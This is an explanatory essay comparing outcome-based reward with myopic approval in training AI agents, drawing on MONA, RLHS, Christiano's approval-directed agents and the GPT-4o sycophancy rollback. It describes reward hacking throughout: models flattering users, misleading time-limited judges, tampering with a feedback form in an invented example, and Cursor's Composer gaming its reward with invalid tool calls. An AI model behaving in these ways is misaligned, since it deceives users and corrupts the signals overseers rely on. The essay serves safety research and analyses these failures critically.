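# Outcome feedback or myopic approval: correcting errors without rewarding manipulation

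## Two ways to grade an action: by its result or by a forecast

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by scoring its actions. A training algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour which earned high scores becomes more likely. Developers have used RL to train programs that play board games and control robots, and they now use it on large language models. The score can come from the action's result, such as whether the program won the game, the code ran or the customer came back. It can also come from an overseer, meaning a person, group or model that looks at the action before it has had any consequences and estimates how useful it will be.

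Grading an action by its result reveals errors that a judge would have missed, but a system that can influence how people measure its results can also earn reward by spoiling the measurement. If a judge scores the action in advance, spoiling a later measurement earns no reward. However, the judge can only reward what looks good at the time, and some bad actions look very good. AI safety researchers disagree about which failure is worse and how much a training method has to give up to avoid either one.

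### Rewards, steps and credit

Most of the vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The agent learns and chooses actions, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. If the interaction divides into separate runs, such as plays of a game, each run is called an episode.

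What counts as a step is less obvious for a language model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines a step as ending when a reward arrives or the environment sends back something the agent could react to. By this definition, a model takes one step when it writes four pages of code without interruption, but forty when it sends forty web requests and reads each reply.

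Ordinary RL does not train the agent to collect the largest next reward. It trains for the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come in the episode:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes next, and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps after that. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls an agent that maximizes this return "myopic". The return from any state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Training algorithms use this relation to pass value back from later states to earlier ones, so a chess move that captures nothing still gains credit if it leads to positions from which the agent tends to win. A state's value is the expected return from it under a given policy, and a value function gives this value for every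 state.

The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward, and it has become harder as language models have turned into agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for solving it and describes agents that run for 10 to more than 100 turns with one success-or-failure reward at the end. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). If the algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over the whole run, dozens of correct actions can get the same penalty as the wrong tool call at turn 3 that preceded them.

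The textbook assumption that matters most here is that an agent cannot change at will how its reward is calculated. Sutton and Barto make this assumption because the reward defines the task. It clearly holds in chess, but it is much less certain for an agent that writes the tests for its own code, works on the same machine as the program that grades it, or spends an hour talking to the person who will rate the conversation.

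### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward through behaviour that its designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes one bad action that itself scores highly. Sycophancy is a familiar example, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear and they rate the answer well. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows a bad strategy in which at least two steps are each needed for the high return.

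In one of their test environments, an agent can exploit the reward in either two steps or one. The agent first writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes code that earns reward for passing them. In the two-step exploit, it writes tests that are correct but trivially easy, then writes poor code that passes them. In the one-step exploit, it cheats only in the coding step, by writing a function that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer from a list.

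Farquhar and colleagues think multi-step hacks are harder to catch than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences than single actions, an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and a long run of actions can lead to situations no overseer has met. This seems right as a general tendency, but whether a hack counts as multi-step depends on where the designer ends a step. If the agent submits its tests and code together, the same easy-test trick counts as a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and advise designers to make the step no larger than the largest unit they can evaluate accurately.

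### How far credit travels, and what the overseer has seen

The term "myopic training" tends to conflate two decisions that a designer can make separately. The first is the algorithm's credit horizon, which is how many steps back a reward can reinforce the actions that led to it. The second is whether the overseer scores an action before or after seeing its results.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah make nearly this distinction in *MONA*, a post that accompanies the paper. They describe two ways a trained agent can come to take the future into account. In "foresight-via-reward", the person who sets the reward has already considered what the action will be good for. In "foresight-via-optimization", the algorithm supplies the foresight by crediting each action with the rewards that come later. A reader asked whether their method amounted to rewarding the process and ignoring outcomes. One of the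 three replied that it also stops the algorithm from crediting earlier actions with later rewards, and called this a "semi-orthogonal axis".

There is a practical reason to keep the choices apart, which *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a preprint that builds on the same work, puts compactly. A short horizon does not help if a hack pays off at once, and approval does not help if the agent can spend many steps working on whoever approves. Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of training:

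| | Overseer scores before seeing results | Overseer scores after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit stops after one step** | MONA (foresight approval) | Ngo's "semi-myopia" (hindsight approval) |
| **Credit runs back through the episode** | Ordinary RL on a forecast score for each step | Ordinary RL on outcomes, its usual form |

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is in the top left cell. Each action earns credit only for its own step, but the score for that step includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The top right cell gets its name from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubts that the benefits of myopic training outweigh its drawbacks. There, the overseer watches the whole trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions) and then scores each action. The algorithm passes no reward back to earlier actions, but the first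 action is still rewarded according to its results, because the overseer does by hand what the algorithm does in the bottom right cell.

This is myopic by the textbook's test, since the agent learns from the immediate reward alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, would not count it as myopic, because it describes myopic training as making no updates based on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. People who disagree about whether myopic training removes the incentive to manipulate can therefore be talking about different cells of the table.

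The bottom left cell, which is easy to overlook, shows that training can score every step without being myopic. If the algorithm adds later rewards to the credit of earlier steps, as ordinary RL does, it can favor an action with a poor score of its own because that action leads to higher rewards later.

The common terms don't settle whether an action also gets credit for rewards at later steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives feedback on a final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. But a method can score every step and still be far-sighted. In MT-GRPO, a training method described in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), an early turn earns its own reward, for instance for the quality of a search, plus a portion of the final outcome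 reward. Even with no outcome reward, an agent in the bottom left cell can gain by creating a false impression at step 2 that raises the overseer's forecasts from step 3 onwards.

Neither choice has to be all or nothing. A designer can let credit travel back two steps, or five. One MONA author suggested that when an agent operates a computer, the overseer should probably see the immediate next state, such as the page that loads after a click. This seems safe and should prevent many silly mistakes.

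### An invented example: the adviser and the feedback form

This example uses made-up figures, chosen so that the schemes grade actions differently. An adviser agent is helping a client. At step one, the agent can give honest advice, flatter the client by praising the client's existing plan, or alter the feedback form so that it records full marks whatever the client enters. At step two, the agent sends the form, the client fills it in, and the score is recorded. An overseer can also score the step-one action before step two.

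| Action at step one | Overseer's forecast score | Outcome recorded one step later | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Altering the form | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose the designer uses foresight approval with one-step credit. The agent learns to flatter, which scores 0.8. This is a single-step hack, because warm, confident praise looks like good advice to someone who has not yet seen the client act on it. Tampering stays at 0.3, because the agent gets no credit for the perfect marks that come later. The overseer did not need to recognise it as tampering. They may have given the low score only because they saw the agent busy with a form and could not see how that helped the client.

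Under outcome feedback with ordinary RL, the step-one action gets no immediate reward, and its credit is the recorded score multiplied by γ. With γ = 1, the three actions get credits of 0.7, 0.2 and 1.0, so the agent learns to alter the form. Outcome feedback corrects the overseer's mistake about flattery, which drops to last place, but it also rewards a multi-step hack whose true value is zero. Heavier discounting does not change the order. At γ = 0.9, the credits are 0.63, 0.18 and 0.90. At γ = 0, all three are zero and the agent has nothing to learn from, so a one-step horizon also needs some form of approval.

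Neither scheme selects honest advice, the best of the three actions by a wide margin.

Credit can still cover only one step while the overseer waits to read the completed form, then gives the step-one action the score shown there. The scores are again 0.7, 0.2 and 1.0, and the agent again learns to tamper. Shortening the horizon gives no protection here, because the corrupted result reaches the first action through the overseer instead of through the algorithm. To do better, the overseer would need a way to check on the client that doesn't rely on the record.

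Combining the two signals can work where each fails alone, but only within a narrow range of weights. Suppose step one is rewarded with its forecast score and step two with the recorded outcome, and ordinary RL sums them with γ = 1. Honest advice and tampering then tie at 1.3, and flattery gets 1.0. Honest advice wins if the outcome gets slightly less weight, but with these figures that weight has to fall between 0.4 and 1. The result also depends on how long the episode runs. If the client fills in the form twice, with the same result each time, tampering beats honest advice by 2.3 to 2.0 under the equally weighted sum, because the outcome reward counts twice and the overseer's low score for step one counts only once.

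Foresight approval can be fixed with a better forecast of what flattery does. The forecast does not have to be exact, because honest advice ranks first whenever flattery scores below 0.6. An overseer who has seen flattery harm a few clients might forecast that accurately. Outcome feedback needs a record that the agent cannot alter. If tampering does not change the form and the client honestly reports having received no advice, the recorded score for tampering falls from 1.0 to 0, and honest advice ranks first with 0.7. The same secure record also corrects the scores of an overseer who judges in hindsight.

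A repair for one scheme does not fix the other. If the overseer scores actions without looking at the form, making the form tamper-proof doesn't help, and flattery still wins with a score of 0.8. Nor do better forecasts help when the reward depends only on the recorded score.

The better forecast must also predict the good the advice will do, rather than the score that will appear on the form. A very able forecaster who is asked to predict the score will correctly answer 1.0 for tampering. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same worry about using a prediction market to make the forecasts, because traders may foresee that an action will earn a high reward without mentioning that it does so in a way nobody intended.

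## The case for feedback from real consequences

An overseer who scores an action in advance has to predict its results, and people make predictable mistakes. They overrate confident answers, like being agreed with, and approve work whose flaws they don't have time to find. Training that rewards their approval will tend to reinforce behaviour that exploits these weaknesses. Supporters of outcome feedback argue that results can correct such errors even when nobody knew where the overseer's judgement was weak. In the adviser example, the overseer didn't have to understand why flattery is persuasive, only to see that the client did badly.

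Supporters of outcome feedback also argue that it can reinforce useful strategies that overseers don't recognize. An overseer who scores actions in advance can reward only what already looks useful. Suppose a chess program finds a sacrifice that repeatedly wins games but looks like a blunder to every available judge. Training on the judges' forecasts would discourage the move, while training on game results would reinforce it.

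### Rating advice before and after the purchase

Developers train many chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a chatbot's responses, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and the chatbot learns to score well with the reward model. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rating given at the end of a conversation is often a forecast. A shopper who has just asked which television to buy doesn't know yet whether the advice was good. The rating depends on what the shopper expects from the television, and that expectation came from the chatbot. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the product can meet them.

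The argument can be put in terms of two averages. Let U be the total discounted benefit that the user gets after the conversation:

- Foresight value = the average of U over the states of the world that the user believes likely after the conversation.
- Hindsight value = the average of U over the states that a separate world model (a model that predicts what will happen) considers likely.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs about the product, but this won't raise the hindsight value if the conversation is never an input to the world model. The chatbot can still influence which product the user picks, which is the influence a good adviser should have.

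Liang and colleagues add that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. That independence removes the reward for lying about a product, but the errors can still do harm. If the world model always overrates one brand, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand.

They also calculate how long an evaluator needs to watch. If the evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the error in comparing the usefulness of two policies is at most

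γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 at N = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF. The total benefit can't exceed 10, so a limit of 9 guarantees almost nothing. At N = 20 it falls to about 1.1, and at N = 50 to about 0.05. The formula covers only the error from stopping too early, not errors that arise because what the evaluator sees is false.

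Exposing real people to bad advice raises practical and ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and then chooses one of three options or none. A world model works out what happens next, such as whether the chosen television has the required resolution. The evaluator then judges which of two chatbots gave better service. In the comparison condition, the evaluator judges straight after the conversation. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, served as both the evaluator and the world model, and the chatbots in training were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

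The chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had access to all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. Some entries were marked as unspecified, so the chatbot could either say that the information was missing or make something up.

The true utility score was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought something that failed their requirement. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if two televisions met the requirement, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scored about 0.77.

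Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but left them worse off. On the shopping task, Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. Since only a failed purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Training on hindsight ratings, given after the outcome was simulated, lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18, shrinking the gap between the two from 1.68 to 0.23. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the large one.

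A chatbot could earn high ratings by making unsupported claims, as one conversation shows. A customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set and claimed it was 8K, although the chatbot's information did not specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

The difference also appeared on questions unrelated to shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before the shopping training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.58 after training with hindsight.

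Simulated customers might be easier to fool than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person worked through one of ten shopping scenarios with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, then rated the service again and decided whether to keep the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
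|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who relied on the immediate ratings in the top row would have found the two chatbots equally good and might have shipped the one with the 64% regret rate. Among that chatbot's users, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so collecting more of them would probably not have helped.

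This is strong evidence that on-the-spot approval can hide a large error, though the setting suits hindsight unusually well. Each customer had one firm requirement, the outcome arrived at once, and the world model had no incentive to misreport it. The chatbot also could not influence what the customer saw afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues keep results out of the overseer's score because of the danger of that kind of influence.

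Even here, hindsight feedback failed to catch some deception. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal that the customer had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues attribute this to "partial hindsight", in which the evaluator learns about the item bought but not about the alternatives.

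### Judges who could not check the answer

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested how well people with little time could find errors in the work of language models before and after RLHF. On one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. On the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 problems for each task and compared the participants' decisions with the correct answers.

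For the reading task, they trained one version with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because human judges in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

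| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The models had become better at getting wrong work accepted. They invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed the full test set.

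These figures should be given much less weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, and a model in that position can learn only to sound right. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model with room for them, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

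Their check is limited too, because they re-ran only one of the three setups, did not repeat the human study, and changed several things at once. The hacking had already disappeared in a version that used the newer model but kept the truncated passages. Even so, the reading figures are now a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is safer to conclude only that training is likely to reward persuasion when neither the model nor the judge can see the facts. This doesn't favour outcome feedback alone, since a better-informed judge was part of the fix in the re-run.

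Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in production systems that learned from their users' reactions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of this kind in a deployed model came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28.

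OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, closely fits the case for outcome feedback. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI initially judged that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In this account, short-term approval was one cause among several, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that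 separated them.

Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of real users, and the results looked good, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The experts' judgement was closer to the truth than the usage data, so the failure is evidence against trusting whatever a company happens to measure after release, as well as against immediate approval. As one of its remedies, OpenAI committed to blocking future launches over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good.

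### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can reward a model for results they can check instead of for someone's approval. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and a program can be run to see whether it works. The Chinese developer DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in January 2025, for correct final answers in mathematics and for code that passed test cases. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model to judge the work because it had found that the model being trained may exploit a reward model's weaknesses during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would add cost and complexity.

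Automatic checks are also practical to run on huge numbers of attempts, and the model gets credit for a right answer even if it used an approach that no overseer would have suggested. If the answer key is fixed and the model can't reach it, the measurement is also secure, because the model can't raise its score by altering a form or charming a customer.

That security comes from the task, and it weakens as soon as the check becomes less complete. The programming half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows this, because its training reward was a checkable outcome. When the reward depended on only the two simplest tests, the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests. When the researchers instead rewarded programs only for passing every test, an average of 34 per problem, correctness rose, and judges became better calibrated and accepted far fewer wrong programs. Both rewards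 came from running the code, but only the stricter one covered most of what the designers wanted.

Tests also don't measure some qualities that users care about. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, rewarded its Composer 2.5 model for brevity and elegance as well as success. Someone has to decide what counts as elegant, so the reward still depends on judgement even when the main result can be checked.

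### Effects that appear weeks later

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that approval in the moment fails most seriously for advice about matters such as a marriage or a career, which can't be checked against a known correct answer. They want AI providers to offer at least one optional mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. They accept continued training on immediate preference for summaries, coding and similar work.

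One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply and may well be true, but hearing it repeatedly over several weeks can stop the user from assessing the situation honestly. A rater who sees only one exchange has no reason to mark the reply down. Even a good rater with plenty of time would miss the harm without seeing the later conversations.

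Anderson and colleagues suggest following up with willing users days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale along with questions about regret or progress. Developers would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers had validated them. The most direct training method would compare whole courses of conversation and prefer those that end in less regret. This avoids working out which of many replies led to the outcome, but it takes the most resources because developers have to gather outcomes over time.

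Their easier options rely more on forecasting. A developer could train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part, or score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Both methods produce a score before the outcome is known. Developers could then use real outcomes to test and improve the forecasts, which seems more practical than waiting a month to reward every reply.

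The paper is a position piece and reports no trial of such a system. It acknowledges that follow-up answers can be sparse and biased, that collecting them raises privacy problems, and that optimising for well-being can become paternalistic. It argues in reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and get less scrutiny. This is a good reason to measure long-term effects, but it doesn't establish that the measurements will be good enough to train on.

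### When the recorded outcome is gamed

The main objection to outcome feedback applies to all of these proposals. Training always uses a record of the consequence rather than the consequence itself. The record might be a test result, a questionnaire or a log of what users clicked, and an agent can learn to improve it without improving anything else.

In 2026, Cursor described how it was training its model Composer on real customers' use, turning their responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The gains were modest. According to a summary by daily.dev, a site for software developers, the model's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

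Training Composer also exposed gaps in the scoring. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, meaning malformed requests to read a file or run a command. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make an invalid call, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned a subtler habit of asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and code it never wrote could not be penalized. The blog AI Beat (2026) reports that questions became more frequent and edits dropped sharply. Asking before a risky change is often good practice, so this habit is harder to fault from a single conversation than a broken request, and it becomes obvious only across many conversations.

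Cursor responds to the objection by saying that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that engineers can use to repair the training. Supporters of outcome feedback can fairly add that real use exposes a measure's faults sooner than a designer could think of them all. The invalid-call loophole was an ordinary oversight, and it was straightforward to fix once Cursor had seen it.

This defence depends on somebody noticing the problem. Both of Composer's habits left traces outside the reward, in malformed requests and falling edit rates, and neither involved hiding anything from the engineers. If an agent altered the feedback form, as in the adviser example, it would get full marks and nobody would report a bug unless they had another way to learn how the client was doing. Engineers also repair the behaviour only after it has reached users. That may be acceptable when the only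 harm is an unnecessary question about code, but the defence is much weaker when the first successful hack could do serious damage or disable the means of discovering it.

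## The case for acting on an overseer's approval

Where a single successful hack could be a disaster, an agent with little reason to attempt one would be better. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a design in *Approval directed agents* (2014). An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

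A goal-directed agent picks whatever action it expects to achieve its goal, even one its overseer would forbid. Under Christiano's rule, consequences still matter, but only through the judgement of the overseer, Hugh. If Hugh expects one action to turn out better than another, he should rate it higher.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh doesn't have to rate them all himself and can oversee many agents. Arthur may have only a moment to choose, but he can try to predict the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought. Christiano also allows this hypothetical Hugh powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight. In the adviser example, the overseer who scored flattery at 0.8 might score it far lower after an afternoon with the client's file, and Arthur tries to predict that considered rating.

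### The limit that Hugh's ability sets

An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so whichever of them is weaker limits how well Arthur can choose. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur will play the moves Hugh thinks are good instead of the moves that are good. Arthur would pass up a winning sacrifice if Hugh still considered it a blunder after thinking for a long time.

Christiano's most interesting answer is that Hugh can rate Arthur's smaller decisions about which lines of play to explore, rather than the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions and Hugh would approve of each one after careful thought, the whole system could play much better than Hugh. Chess suits this approach because every line eventually ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which Hugh can recognise. A company choosing a strategy has no such endpoint to search towards, and an analysis can go wrong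 even when each step looks sensible.

### Why mistakes might do less harm

A goal-directed system with the wrong goal may never correct it, and has an incentive to stop anyone else from doing so. Christiano also worries that designers will lock in subtler choices too early, such as the agent's decision theory or its starting assumptions about the world. An approval-directed agent requires designers to make very few of these choices in advance. When something unforeseen happens, it does what Hugh would approve of, which can include repairing its own design or replacing Hugh with a better overseer.

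Christiano's later post *Abstract approval-direction* applies this to an agent whose users have told it to shut down, although it believes it could serve them better by staying on. The agent shuts down if its users would rate that more highly than staying on, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule about obedience.

Christiano also expects errors in the design to make the agent ineffective rather than hostile. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and rates actions only superficially. *Approval directed agents* predicts that Arthur will do careless work and that someone will soon notice, unless Hugh has approved of actions that conceal the problem. An agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal would have its own reason to hide the mistake.

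This argument is persuasive for apathy, but less so for a steady bias. If Hugh likes being flattered and would still like it after long thought, Arthur will become an effective flatterer, and Hugh will see nothing wrong with the result. A flatterer is still better than an agent that takes control of the feedback form, but "ineffective" doesn't quite describe it.

### Strengthening the overseer and the agent together

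Christiano would start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both in parallel, because he does not expect one unaided person to oversee ever more capable systems. The agent, Arthur, could advise the overseer, Hugh, while he rates actions, help him design a better overseer, or become the overseer of a more powerful successor. This works only if the early overseers approve of handing over to stronger ones and can recognise a real improvement.

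The overseer's task may also be easier than it sounds. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, not know where it is, using at least as much evidence and thinking time as the AI has. By contrast, judging a whole possible future could require knowledge that humanity doesn't yet have.

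The difficulty is giving the overseer everything the AI knows. If the AI has read ten thousand documents and noticed a pattern across them, a human overseer will need other AI systems to find and explain it. Christiano leaves open whether these systems can convey everything the AI "understands".

### The bridge and the all-or-nothing rating

Even an overseer who knows more than the agent can mislead it by choosing a bad rating scale. In Christiano's example, the agent, Arthur, must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives a rating of 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. There is a 99% chance that crossing is the best action, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for turning back. Arthur crosses, because this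 scale gives a fatal collapse and a needless detour the same rating of 0.

Christiano suggests two remedies. Hugh can rate actions by what Arthur knows, so that crossing scores well only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make ratings reflect the stakes, giving a collapse a very low score and deducting only a little for excessive caution. The table applies all three rules. The 1% chance comes from Christiano, and the ratings for stakes are invented.

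| How Hugh rates | If the bridge would hold | If the bridge would collapse | Arthur's expected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Cross 1, turn back 0 | Cross 0, turn back 1 | Cross 0.99, turn back 0.01 |
| By the stakes | Cross 1, turn back 0.995 | Cross 0, turn back 1 | Cross 0.99, turn back 0.995 |
| By what Arthur knows | Cross 0, turn back 1 | Cross 0, turn back 1 | Cross 0, turn back 1 |

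Rating by the stakes requires some precision. If a needless detour scored 0.95 instead of 0.995, Arthur would still cross, because turning back has to score about 0.99 to outweigh a 1% risk when the lowest possible score is zero. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

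### Learning from ratings that arrive later

If Arthur understands English, a designer can ask it to predict what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. Christiano also considers a harder case, in which Arthur has only past ratings to learn from. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Hugh may later rate any action from any earlier time, and Arthur uses the rating to update its predictions.

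Christiano says that Arthur will make no effort to manipulate Hugh's ratings, unlike AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximize its future reward. He says this even though a clever Arthur will eventually work out that "approval" means whatever Hugh types in later, which seems to give it a reason to influence what he types.

He explained the difference in a discussion of the proposal. Suppose action X would raise all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If the ratings start at 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, they become 0.7 and 0.8 once Arthur has done X. An agent that maximizes its next reward compares 0.7 for doing X with 0.6 for doing Y, and chooses X. Arthur compares the two actions under the same set of ratings. Y is rated higher under both the original ratings (0.6 to 0.5) and the inflated ones (0.8 to 0.7), so inflating the ratings gains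 Arthur nothing.

Arthur can learn to make this comparison only if Hugh sometimes rates actions that Arthur did not take. If Hugh rated only the chosen action, the data would show 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, and Arthur would learn to inflate the ratings after all.

The protection is also weaker when manipulation changes the order of Hugh's ratings. A reader asked Christiano about an argument that would give Hugh alien values and make him approve of Arthur's having presented it. Suppose that the ordinary Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.8 and presenting the argument at 0.1, while the manipulated Hugh would give them 0.2 and 1.0. (These figures are invented.) A next-reward maximizer compares 0.8 with 1.0 and presents the argument. Arthur's choice depends on p, its estimate of the chance that Hugh will end up manipulated:

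- Doing nothing: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p
- Presenting the argument: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p

Arthur presents the argument if p is above about 47%. But p depends partly on what Arthur expects to do, so its expectation that it will manipulate Hugh can become self-fulfilling. Christiano accepted this and put more weight on keeping each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and on asking how Hugh would rate the action if it hadn't happened. He had already said in the original post that he wouldn't use this version in a high-stakes situation.

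### Approval inside the agent

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and it might pursue goals internally to do so. For example, it might choose a calculation to improve a prediction. Christiano would rather have Arthur choose the calculation because Hugh would approve of that step too.

His reason is that Hugh will rate some harmful actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find one. But Hugh probably wouldn't approve of a search for his own errors, so an agent that needs his approval for each internal step wouldn't start one. *In defense of maximization*, another of Christiano's posts, adds that these requests for approval have to stop somewhere, because a program can't seek approval for every operation it uses to predict approval. They could stop at routines weaker than the overseer, which would be much less able to find dangerous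 loopholes.

*Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes two ways to organize such an agent. Designers can choose each internal decision for its effect on the rating of the final action, or give each decision its own rating. Christiano prefers separate ratings where possible, but warns that common training methods may be too crude to provide them, in which case the system would end up optimizing its internal steps for the final rating.

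This makes internal approval the least secure part of the proposal. Designers would need to understand an agent's reasoning well enough to rate it, and they would need a training method that uses those ratings. Without both, the agent may still search for Hugh's errors.

### Christiano's own doubts

*Approval directed agents* names three research priorities. Christiano asks whether approval-directed agents can be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether examples alone can define approval. He is cautiously optimistic about both. He is less sure whether designers can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it, and thinks this is probably the most important question.

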